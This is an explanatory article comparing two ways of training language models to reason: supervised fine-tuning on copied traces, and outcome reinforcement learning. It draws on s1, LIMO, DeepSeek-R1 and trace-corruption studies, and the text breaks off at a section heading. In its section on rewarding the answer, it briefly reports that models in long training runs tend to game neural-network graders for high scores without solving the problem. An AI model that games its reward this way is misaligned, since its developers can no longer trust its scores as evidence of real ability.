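# Learning to Reason by Copying Traces or by Reinforcement Learning

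## Two ways to train a model to reason at length

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it gives a final answer. The working often includes checks of earlier results and switches from one approach to another. Developers produce such models in two main ways. One is to train a model to reproduce worked solutions from an existing reasoning model, as *s1* (2025) did with 1,000 examples. The other is to let a model attempt problems by itself and reward the attempts that end in the right answer, which is the main method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both methods can produce very similar text, down to the word "wait" before a second thought. But they use that text quite differently in training, as a small puzzle shows.

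### Tokens, traces and a puzzle

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question and any text that already follows it, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The model is therefore a distribution $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ the tokens so far, $y_t$ the next token and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Both kinds of training only change $\theta$, making some continuations more likely and others less likely.

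The reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. DeepSeek prompts the model to put its trace between one pair of tags and its answer between another, so a program can tell them apart.

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle used in many experiments on reasoning. In the version in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025), the player gets four numbers and a target. At each step, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers and replaces them with the result, using each original number exactly once. In one puzzle, the player has to make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22. Four numbers contain six pairs, so with four operations there are 24 possible first moves. There are then 12 moves for the three remaining numbers and 4 for the last two, which gives 1,152 paths in total. The player can check any path with a few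 calculations, but has to search to find one that reaches the target.

Here is a trace for that puzzle, slightly shortened:

1. 96 − 78 = 18, which leaves 11, 22 and 18.
2. 22 − 11 = 11, which leaves 18 and 11.
3. 18 − 11 = 7, and 7 is not 16.
4. 18 + 11 = 29, and 29 is not 16.
5. Return to 11, 22 and 18.
6. 22 ÷ 11 = 2, which leaves 18 and 2.
7. 18 − 2 = 16, and 16 is the target.

(Multiplying or dividing 18 and 11 does not give 16 either.) A search program wrote the original, which includes one more dead end before 22 ÷ 11.

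Backtracking is a step in a trace that abandons an earlier step and resumes from a point before it. For example, step 5 discards 22 − 11 = 11 and keeps 96 − 78 = 18. Self-verification is a step that checks an earlier result, such as the comparisons with 16 in steps 3, 4 and 7, and the check can pass or fail. Both terms have exact counterparts in search algorithms. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) treats a Countdown puzzle as a tree whose nodes are the sets of numbers still available. Backtracking is a move between nodes that the search has already explored, and a "goal check" compares the current node with the target. The training text includes both operations explicitly but omits the rule of thumb that estimates how close a node is to the target, so even a trace that looks complete records only part of the search behind it.

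Large models write their traces in ordinary prose, so researchers have to recognize backtracking and verification by their wording. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give "This approach won't work because..." as a typical opening for backtracking and "Let's verify this result by..." for verification, and they use another language model to do the labelling. The two behaviors are easy to confuse because a failed check often comes right before a change of course. The labelling rules in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count only the check as verification and only the turn to an alternative as backtracking; continuing to the next computation is not backtracking. Such labels cover only what a model writes down. In one of the Countdown runs in *Cognitive Behaviors*, a model late in training stopped commenting on its results and tried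 one solution after another until one worked. Counting checking phrases would make this look like a decline in checking.

### Copying the trace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each next token in a given text. For a question $x$ and a trace $y$ of $T$ tokens, it adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

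Using natural logarithms, a token to which the model gives probability 0.1 adds 2.30 to this sum, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token at 1 adds nothing. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting each token of the given text from the true text before it. When the text comes from another model, the procedure is a form of distillation, with that model as the teacher and the model in training as the student.

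No term in the sum depends on whether a step was good. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, shows this by writing SFT and reinforcement learning as one formula. Each token contributes its gradient, the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make that token more likely, multiplied by a weight. Under SFT every token has a weight of 1, so training on the Countdown trace raises the probability of the wrong step, "22 − 11 = 11", as well as that of its correction, "22 ÷ 11 = 2".

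SFT even does a little harm at the first fork. Once the trace has reached 11, 22 and 18 and the model has written "22", the next token in the training text is a minus sign, so SFT makes the minus sign likelier at that point. Because probabilities sum to one, the other tokens together lose what the minus sign gains, and they include the division sign, which would have led straight to 16. SFT makes division likelier only later, after the text already contains the dead end. Qin and colleagues write that models that learn by next-token prediction imitate their traces "including making the mistake before fixing it."

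Qin and colleagues also prepared traces with the mistakes cut out. For this puzzle, the short version has three operations: 96 − 78 = 18, 22 ÷ 11 = 2, 18 − 2 = 16. But a model trained only on clean solutions gets no examples of recovering from a mistake, and on a new puzzle it cannot predict which first move will be bad. *Stream of Search* argued for training on messy searches out of concern that, without practice in recovering, a model would let one early error spoil everything after it.

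### Rewarding the answer

Outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL) uses questions whose answers a program can check, and needs no written solutions. The model samples several attempts at a question, the program scores each attempt as a whole, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and the correct format, and none to the intermediate steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided neural networks as graders on these tasks because a model in a long training run tends to find ways to get high scores from them without solving the problem.

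The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), "policy" being the term in reinforcement learning for the model's distribution over next tokens. It judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose that a model makes four attempts at the Countdown puzzle. One of them is the trace above. The other three also begin with 96 − 78 = 18 and 22 − 11 = 11, but go on to 29 and offer that as the answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is

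$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433,$$

so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (This takes the standard deviation with division by the group size, the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Software that divides by one less than the group size would arrive at +1.5 and −0.5.)

Every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. In the successful attempt, the mistaken step "22 − 11 = 11" gets +1.73, the same as the return in step 5. On its own, a rewarded attempt therefore reinforces its mistake, just as a copied trace does. But the three failures contain the same wrong step at the same place, each with −0.58, so the four contributions cancel. The return occurs only in the successful attempt, so its +1.73 is not cancelled. If one of the other attempts had gone directly to 22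 ÷ 11, it would also have received a positive advantage, and division would have become more likely at the first fork. In practice the cancellation is only rough, because GRPO in its original form also divides by the length of each attempt, and sampled attempts seldom match word for word. It takes many groups to distinguish a helpful step from the steps that merely accompanied it.

The full objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the text's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that sampled it. It limits the effect of this ratio so that one update does not move the model too far, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), replaces GRPO's group mean with a prediction of future reward from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. Gandhi, Chakravarthy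 and colleagues ran their Countdown experiments with PPO, so outcome RL does not require GRPO.

If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness for problems that are far too easy or far too hard. If all four attempts at the puzzle had stopped at 29, the rewards would not have trained the model to backtrack. Outcome RL can strengthen a behavior only if the model already sometimes produces it in successful attempts.

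### Whose text the model learns from

On-policy training uses text that the current model produces during training, while off-policy training uses text from another source. SFT on a teacher's traces is off-policy, and outcome RL in the form above is on-policy, so comparing them changes both who wrote the text and how training weights it. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* held the weighting fixed by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on correct solutions. The initial model wrote all the solutions for one run, while the current version wrote them for the other as training went on. The runs scored similarly early on, but the on-policy run later moved clearly ahead on both mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes this to the two sources of text being nearly identical at first and diverging as the model changes. Neither run used text from a separate teacher, so the experiment probably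 understates how much the sources can differ.

Some methods combine the two approaches. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and the teacher supplies a training signal on each token. A warm-up, or cold start, is much more common and consists of a short stage of SFT before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* that the warm-up is meant to give the later training a stable starting point. DeepSeek-R1 had a warm-up on thousands of examples, unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had none.

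Here, "base model" means the model before the reasoning training in question. It may have had only pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, or instruction tuning as well, which trains it on requests paired with suitable responses. DeepSeek started both of its models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained.

### How researchers score the result

A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a puzzle in a quarter of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.75^4$, or about 68%. Pass@k at large $k$ thus indicates how many of the problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 indicates how reliably it solves them. Extra attempts help a user only if there is some way to pick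 out a correct one, which is trivial in Countdown but not in many real tasks.

Papers on this subject often use three tests. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) describes AIME 2024 as that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest of 30 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between single runs mean little. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, which come from the test set of an older collection named MATH, according to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026). GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *s1* cites a score of 69.7% for experts with doctorates in the relevant field.

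These scores don't show how a model learned to produce its answers. A model trained on the Countdown trace and one trained only with rewards might both write "Return to 11, 22 and 18" and both finish at 16. The first would be doing imitated backtracking, which it learned by SFT on traces that contain such steps, and the second would be doing RL-trained backtracking, which outcome RL has shaped. Does imitated backtracking generalize to unfamiliar problems, and to errors that no teacher ever made, as RL-trained backtracking does? And does either kind have goal content, meaning that an outcome the model is steering toward governs when it turns back, and not just that the model writes words like "16 is the target"?

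## Fine-tuning on copied traces: s1, LIMO and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

Copying an existing reasoning model's traces costs far less than training one by reinforcement learning, and it works well. In early 2025, s1 and LIMO each fine-tuned an ordinary model on about a thousand worked examples. Both models beat the 44.6% that o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, had scored on AIME 2024. DeepSeek applied the same method with about 800,000 samples. It is less clear how much of this success comes from the traces and how much from the models that copied them.

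### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The team behind *s1* collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included science olympiads, law-school entrance tests, crosswords, AIME contests up to 2021 and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The team then cut the pool in three stages:

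1. Quality. Dropping the questions on which Google's interface had returned errors left 54,116. Dropping examples with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, left 51,581.
2. Difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted every question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them. The team removed whatever either model could solve, which left 24,496.
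3. Diversity. Claude sorted the questions by field, using the subject classification of the American Mathematical Society. A program then chose a field at random, chose a question within it, and repeated this until it had 1,000.

Within a field, the draw strongly favored questions with long traces, because the team reasoned that harder questions need longer working. Each question had a weight of $2^{-\text{rank}}$, with the longest trace ranked first, so the longest had about one chance in two and the next about one in four. The team included 384 questions without a draw because it trusted their sources. These were old AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and MATH problems that it had answered correctly with traces of more than 5,600 tokens. The final set, s1K, therefore leans toward the exam families later used as tests, although it contains none of the test questions.

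s1K holds 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 per example. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already had both pretraining and instruction tuning. It went through the 1,000 examples five times in batches of 16. That took 315 updates, or 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

A student model also learns when to stop from the traces it copies. In a trial run, the team cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the endings of 74% of them. The resulting model averaged 20,721 tokens per AIME problem and scored 30.0%, while a model trained on uncut examples averaged 6,984 tokens and scored 50.0%. *s1* explains that a model trained on cut examples gets less practice in moving from a trace to an answer, so it tends to keep reasoning.

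The finished model solved 50.0% of AIME 2024, against 26.7% for the same model before the fine-tuning. That is 15 problems out of 30, up from 8. MATH500 rose from 84.0% to 92.6% and GPQA Diamond from 49.0% to 56.6%. Gemini itself scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, so the student came within three problems of its teacher. (These figures leave out the paper's device of appending "Wait" at test time, which brings AIME 2024 to 56.7%.)

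### How much the selection mattered

*s1* also reports results for the same student trained on other selections from the pool. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7% on AIME 2024. Examples chosen only for variety of field gave 26.7%, no better than the untrained student. All 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, but training took 394 processor-hours, compared with 7 for s1K. *s1* concludes from these results that the selection has to combine quality, difficulty and diversity.

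The confidence intervals support only part of that conclusion. They come from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the results 10,000 times with replacement and records how the difference between two models varies. On AIME 2024, the 95% interval for the full pool relative to s1K runs from −13.3 to +20.0 points, so the model trained on the full pool could solve four fewer problems or six more. The set chosen only for variety is clearly worse than s1K, with an interval of −40.0 to −10.0. The interval for the set with the longest traces runs from −36.7 to 0.

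The differences are smaller on the larger tests. The random set trails s1K by 2.4 points on MATH500 and 5.6 on GPQA Diamond, with intervals of −4.8 to 0.0 and −12.6 to +2.5, and the longest traces beat s1K on GPQA Diamond, 59.6% to 57.6%. The intervals also don't account for the choice of random examples, and another random thousand might have scored differently. *s1* also reports that the same model's scores can change noticeably with a different batch size, even if it always picks the most probable token. A tiny numerical difference can change one token thousands of tokens into a trace and lead the model to a different answer.

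So the evidence for careful selection comes mostly from AIME. There is better evidence that adding more data helped little, because 59 times as many traces from the same teacher brought no gain that these tests could detect.

Changing the teacher did bring one. A week after the release, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training. The new model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, where the original had managed only 26.7%. The questions, the student and the training procedure were the same. Seven more problems on one contest is a lot to gain from new traces alone, and it suggests that the choice of teacher matters at least as much as the choice of questions. (Traces from Claude 3.7 worked less well than those from DeepSeek-R1.)

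### The LIMO hypothesis

Around the same time, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew a general claim from similar results in *LIMO*. In their "Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis", they argue that a model whose pretraining has already covered the knowledge a subject requires needs only a few well-made demonstrations to reason at a high level. The number it needs, which they call the elicitation threshold, depends on how complete its knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how hard the task is. They also hold that the model must have room to write at length, since it applies its knowledge in the long trace.

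On this view, reinforcement learning is just a compute-intensive way to find good traces that a careful person could put together directly.

The LIMO dataset is smaller than s1K and has harder problems. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then ran much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on the rest and kept only the problems that these models often failed to solve. After balancing the selection across fields, they had 817 problems. They collected official solutions where these existed and added others.

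The version of the paper that describes these 817 examples reports 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH, compared with 6.5% and 59.2% for earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data. It also reports an improvement of 40.5 points across ten benchmarks. These comparisons are weak evidence for the value of a small dataset, because the older training sets also differed in their problems and solutions, and 6.5% is well below the 26.7% that *s1* reports for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with no reasoning training. The s1 ablation is a better test of dataset size because it keeps the teacher fixed, and there the large set did about as well as the small one. A plausible reading of both results is that long, exploratory traces help a great deal and that a model needs few of them.

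Yang (2026), one of the four lead authors on s1, draws a stronger conclusion in his Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*. He argues that if 1,000 examples are enough, "reasoning capability must already be latent in the pretrained weights", and the fine-tuning only teaches the model to set it out as an explicit chain of steps. He adds that no later training, by copying or by reward, can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied.

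The word "must" goes too far. The s1 student had already been instruction-tuned, so its latent ability may have come partly from that tuning. If fine-tuning merely released a fixed ability, it is also hard to explain why the student scored nearly twice as high on AIME 2025 after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces as it did after training on Gemini's traces for the same questions. Ye and colleagues could answer that DeepSeek-R1's traces were better demonstrations, which is the other half of their hypothesis. But unless someone can measure the model's knowledge or the quality of the examples independently, a defender can blame any failure on one or the other.

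### DeepSeek's 800,000 samples

DeepSeek first made its large dataset for one stage of training DeepSeek-R1 itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company sampled several responses to each question from the model after a first round of reinforcement learning and kept only the correct ones. Where no simple rule could check an answer, it used another DeepSeek model to compare the answer with a reference solution. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. About 200,000 other samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many of them came from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model.

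The set contains exactly 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in programming. They average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion, roughly 900 times as many as in s1K. The reasoning part contains only traces whose answers passed a check, whereas a grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in s1K correct. The method therefore uses reward indirectly, by selecting reasoning traces according to their final answers.

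DeepSeek used this data to fine-tune smaller models from the Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, and released them publicly. The 32-billion-parameter version was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. The following table compares it with the small-data models, using figures from *s1*.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
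| s1 (Gemini traces) | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 (DeepSeek-R1 traces) | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3 | 44.6 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 800,000 | 72.6 or 58.3 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The last row gives two scores for AIME 2024 because *s1* reports 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another. DeepSeek's far larger dataset yields about 16 points more than a thousand traces from the same teacher if the higher figure is right, but less than 2 points more if the lower one is. The lower figure calls for some caution, because in the same table the distilled 14-billion-parameter model scores 61.7%, above both the 32-billion and the 70-billion versions. On the other three tests, s1.1 and DeepSeek's model score almost the same. None of the four tests measures programming or general writing, which make up nearly half of DeepSeek's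 samples.

### Copying and reward from the same starting model

None of these results shows how copying compares with outcome RL, because the models had different starting points. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, made a closer comparison. They started from Qwen2.5-32B with only its pretraining rather than from Qwen2.5-Instruct, the starting point for both s1 and LIMO, which they said has typically had some reinforcement learning already. They trained it on all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, with one DeepSeek-R1 trace for each. They kept every trace, including those with wrong answers (85.4% of the answers were correct).

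The reinforcement learning side of the comparison consisted of three public models that other groups had trained from the same pretrained model. DAPO-32B was trained on 17,000 problems, ORZ-32B on 57,000 and SimpleRL-32B on 8,000. The tests included the February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Scores are averaged over 32 runs for AIME and HMMT, and over 8 runs for the other two tests.

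| Test | 920 copied traces | DAPO-32B | ORZ-32B | SimpleRL-32B | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 34.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 34.9 |
| MATH500 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 70.1 |

The model trained on copied traces scores highest on every test, including GPQA Diamond, although it was trained only on mathematics. On AIME 2025, it solves 74.7% of problems within eight attempts (pass@8), compared with 53.4% for the best RL-trained model, so its lead is not only due to greater reliability. A version trained on just 100 randomly chosen traces already beat all three RL-trained models on that contest.

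Hu and colleagues also varied the teacher. The student did even better when trained on traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scoring 66.7% on AIME 2024 and 64.6% on AIME 2025. When trained on solutions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not produce long reasoning traces, it scored 12.5% on AIME 2024, lower than the pretrained model. The improvement therefore depends on the kind of solution paired with the 920 contest problems, and practice on the problems alone does not explain it.

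These results also partly support Yang's argument, because a few hundred traces are enough for a model with no instruction tuning. The ability that copying draws on therefore does not have to come from instruction tuning.

### What the comparison leaves unequal

The largest imbalance is that the comparison of training compute omits the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher. Hu and colleagues put their own training at under 3 hours on at most 16 processors, and the RL-trained models at typically more than 48 hours on more than 64. That is under 50 processor-hours against more than 3,000, but the lower figure excludes the teacher's training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero alone went through 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts by a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek then used traces from that model to prepare the warm-up for DeepSeek-R1, which had further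 reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning contributed to both sides of the comparison, which makes it hard to tell which method creates the ability to reason. This hardly matters to a developer who can download DeepSeek-R1's traces and is better off copying them. A fairer comparison would count the teacher's training or use a teacher of the same size as the student. The run with QwQ-32B comes close to the second option. The Qwen team announced that model under the title "Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning", so the best traces in the study came from a 32-billion-parameter model with RL in its training. This suggests that the three weaker RL-trained models don't show the limit of what RL can achieve at this size.

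Those three models also had other handicaps. DAPO-32B, for example, was trained only on problems with whole-number answers. On one MATH500 problem it calculated 3/56 but gave 3 as its final answer, and on a multiple-choice question about planets it chose option C but again answered 3. This probably explains why it scores below the pretrained model on MATH500, and it may have lowered its HMMT score too. It cannot explain the gap on AIME, where every answer is a whole number.

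Some of the lead of the model trained on copied traces may come from its longer output, which gave it more computation at test time. On AIME 2024 it averaged 13,975 tokens per problem, compared with 10,174 for ORZ-32B, 7,916 for DAPO-32B and 1,182 for SimpleRL-32B. On MATH500, where it and ORZ-32B wrote almost the same amount, the gap between them was 3.1 points. Both scored above 90%, however, which left little room for a larger gap.

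Another worry is contamination, because a model's score overstates its ability on new problems if its training data included the test problems. AIME 2024 was held in late January and early February 2024, before Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek-R1 was released, so the training data of both models could have included its problems. *s1* removed training questions that shared long runs of words with test questions, but such a filter misses paraphrases and translations, and it doesn't affect the student's pretraining data.

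Results on the newer contests are a partial check for leaked answers. In the study by Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning on copied traces beats the best RL-trained model by 10.6 points on AIME 2024, 16.7 on AIME 2025 and 13.7 on HMMT 2025. If leaked answers to the 2024 contest explained this lead, it would be larger on AIME 2024 than on the newer contests. s1's score looks more suspicious, because it drops from 50.0% on AIME 2024 to 26.7% on AIME 2025. But leakage into the student's pretraining can't fully explain that drop, since s1.1 used the same student and the same questions and fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%.

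The choice of base model also limits the result. The pretrained Qwen2.5-32B is very sensitive to prompt format. Hu and colleagues measured 16.8% on AIME 2024 with the bare problem, but 4.7% and 5.8% with two standard prompt formats. They used the best of the three as their baseline; a lower one could have made the gain from either kind of training look much larger. Model size may also change the outcome. On DeepSeek's far larger base model, reinforcement learning alone reached 77.9% on AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues suggest that a base model of that size may already write some reflective steps for the reward to strengthen. Their finding is about models of around 32 billion parameters, and they say it needs testing at other sizes.

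### Small sets of traces in 2026

Researchers were still training on s1's questions in September 2026, now mainly to study how copying works with little compute. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1's traces for the 1,000 questions to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model originally used for s1, and the newer Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had only pretraining. They also used 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of 1.2 million. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 63.9% across AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500 with the small set and 65.8% with the large one. A hundredfold increase in examples again brought only a small gain, though the two sets differ in more than size.

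They mainly asked whether the student needs the whole trace. They split each trace into steps and kept only the beginning, only the end, or both. Removing just the middle worked best. The 32-billion-parameter student averaged 75.2% this way, compared with 73.5% with complete traces, 73.7% with only beginnings and 71.8% with only endings. The advantage over complete traces is small, a little over one problem on AIME 2024, and for Qwen3-8B-Base it is only 0.6 points on average.

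Still, the cut did no visible harm. Hwang and colleagues say that repeated checks and backtracking often accumulate in the middle of a trace. They also report that shortened traces help in reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and note that SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning, as a warm-up.

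## Which features of a trace the student learns

A copied trace contains facts and calculations, a final answer, a characteristic vocabulary and an order of steps, and SFT trains the student on all of them at once. Researchers have tested which of these raise the student's scores by corrupting one at a time in the training text and comparing the resulting students. Wrong answers and calculations lower scores surprisingly little, while shuffling the steps lowers them a lot. Training on traces that switch between approaches too often also lowers scores, even if every trace ends in the right answer.

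### Damaging traces on purpose

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used the same student as s1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 4,618 mathematics traces with correct final answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B. They also made damaged versions of this set and trained a fresh copy of the student on each with the same settings. They tested each student on AIME 2024, MATH500, AMC 2023 (a contest easier than AIME), and OlympiadBench.

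Some of the changes affected content. In one version, the team replaced the traces with the same number that ended in wrong answers. In others, they replaced a share of the digits with random ones, so a trace might contain "1 + 1 = 3". They also made versions with a share of keywords such as "wait" and "let me think again" removed.

The other changes affected the sequence of steps in the trace. A language model split each trace into steps, starting a new one at each check, backtrack or other break in linear reasoning. The team then deleted some of the steps, replaced them with random steps from other traces, or shuffled them. They did not change the written-out solution after the trace.

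| Training traces | Share changed | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct and undamaged | – | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | all | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Random digits | 20 / 50 / 70 / 100% | 30.0 / 36.7 / 30.0 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 64.2 / 62.0 / 2.7 |
| Keywords removed | 20 / 50 / 100% | 33.3 / 36.7 / 33.3 | 62.3 / 65.9 / 63.0 |
| Steps deleted | 33 / 67 / 100% | 23.3 / 26.7 / 13.3 | 62.3 / 53.5 / 49.5 |
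| Steps from other traces | 33 / 67 / 100% | 33.3 / 20.0 / 10.0 | 63.7 / 52.0 / 44.5 |
| Steps shuffled | 33 / 67 / 100% | 33.3 / 26.7 / 23.3 | 62.3 / 57.2 / 56.1 |

(The paper prints 56.7 as the untrained student's average, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.)

Training on traces with wrong final answers lowered the average score by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points. Even this drop may be noise, because removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower score than removing half or all of them, which suggests that chance can move these averages by a few points. The largest changes to the sequence of steps had effects well outside that range. Shuffling every step lowered the score by 10.2 points, deleting every step by 16.8, and replacing every step by 21.8.

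Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than content. By structure they mean how checks, reflections and returns connect the steps into a coherent whole. In the Countdown trace, if a random digit turns "18 + 11 = 29" into "18 + 11 = 39", the line is false but still fits the sequence, in which this branch fails and the trace goes back to try 22 ÷ 11. If "Return to 11, 22 and 18" moves to the top, every calculation is still true, but the return makes no sense because nothing has failed yet.

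The students trained on shuffled steps wrote this kind of text. Over 92% of their responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", with nothing before it to reconsider. SFT should produce such openings, because shuffling had moved steps that begin with these words to the start of many traces. Students trained on traces that included steps from other traces announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

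Vocabulary is a poor guide to which features of a trace help the student. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model's word frequencies on AIME 2024 closely resembled those of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. But the student trained without keywords did almost as well as the one trained with them, and removing a word like "wait" from a trace leaves in place the change of approach that follows it. The student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used the keywords 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, yet scored no better than the untrained model.

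The student also seems to need few new facts. Li, Cao and colleagues got similar scores with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only added parameters that make up under 5% of the total.

### How far the evidence goes against content

The paper's subtitle overstates the case by saying that structure, not content, is what matters. Disturbing a third of the steps gave averages between 62.3 and 63.7, which is within the range of 62.0 to 65.9 that all but one of the changes to content produced. The most destructive change was to content, since the student trained on entirely random digits could hardly solve anything.

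Replacing 70% of digits with random ones could be harmless, and replacing all of them very harmful, for a simple statistical reason. A random replacement is still right one time in ten. With 70% of digits replaced, the correct digit therefore appears with probability 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, and each of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.07. A student that learned these frequencies exactly would still give the correct digit the highest probability, and would write it if the program always chose the most probable token. With every digit replaced, all ten have probability 0.1, so the student can't learn which one is correct. Random errors may simply cancel out at 70%, so that result doesn't show that the student ignores numbers.

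A real teacher's errors are not random, but students can learn despite many of them too. *s1* reports that its grader accepted only 53.6% of the answers in s1K, and 63.0% of those in DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same questions. The team deliberately kept the wrong answers to capture the process of reasoning, not only correct solutions. s1.1, which was trained on the R1 traces, scored higher than s1, but it had a different teacher as well as more correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much correctness contributed.

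*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which students trained on unfiltered traces outperformed students trained only on those with correct answers. Filtering usually shrinks the training set, which may explain part of the difference. The same paper cites a result by Lippmann and Yang (2025) that points the other way: traces with the right style and wrong answers improved on the base model, but their counterparts with correct answers did better. (In puzzle experiments, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues found that wrong solutions could also serve as a warm-up for reinforcement learning.)

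Part of the explanation is probably that most mistakes in a long trace don't contribute to its final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 1,260 traces into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it draws on. In traces from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, often because the trace had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A student that copies such a trace sees many errors, but mostly where the text then moves on to something else.

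### Two teachers, the same problems

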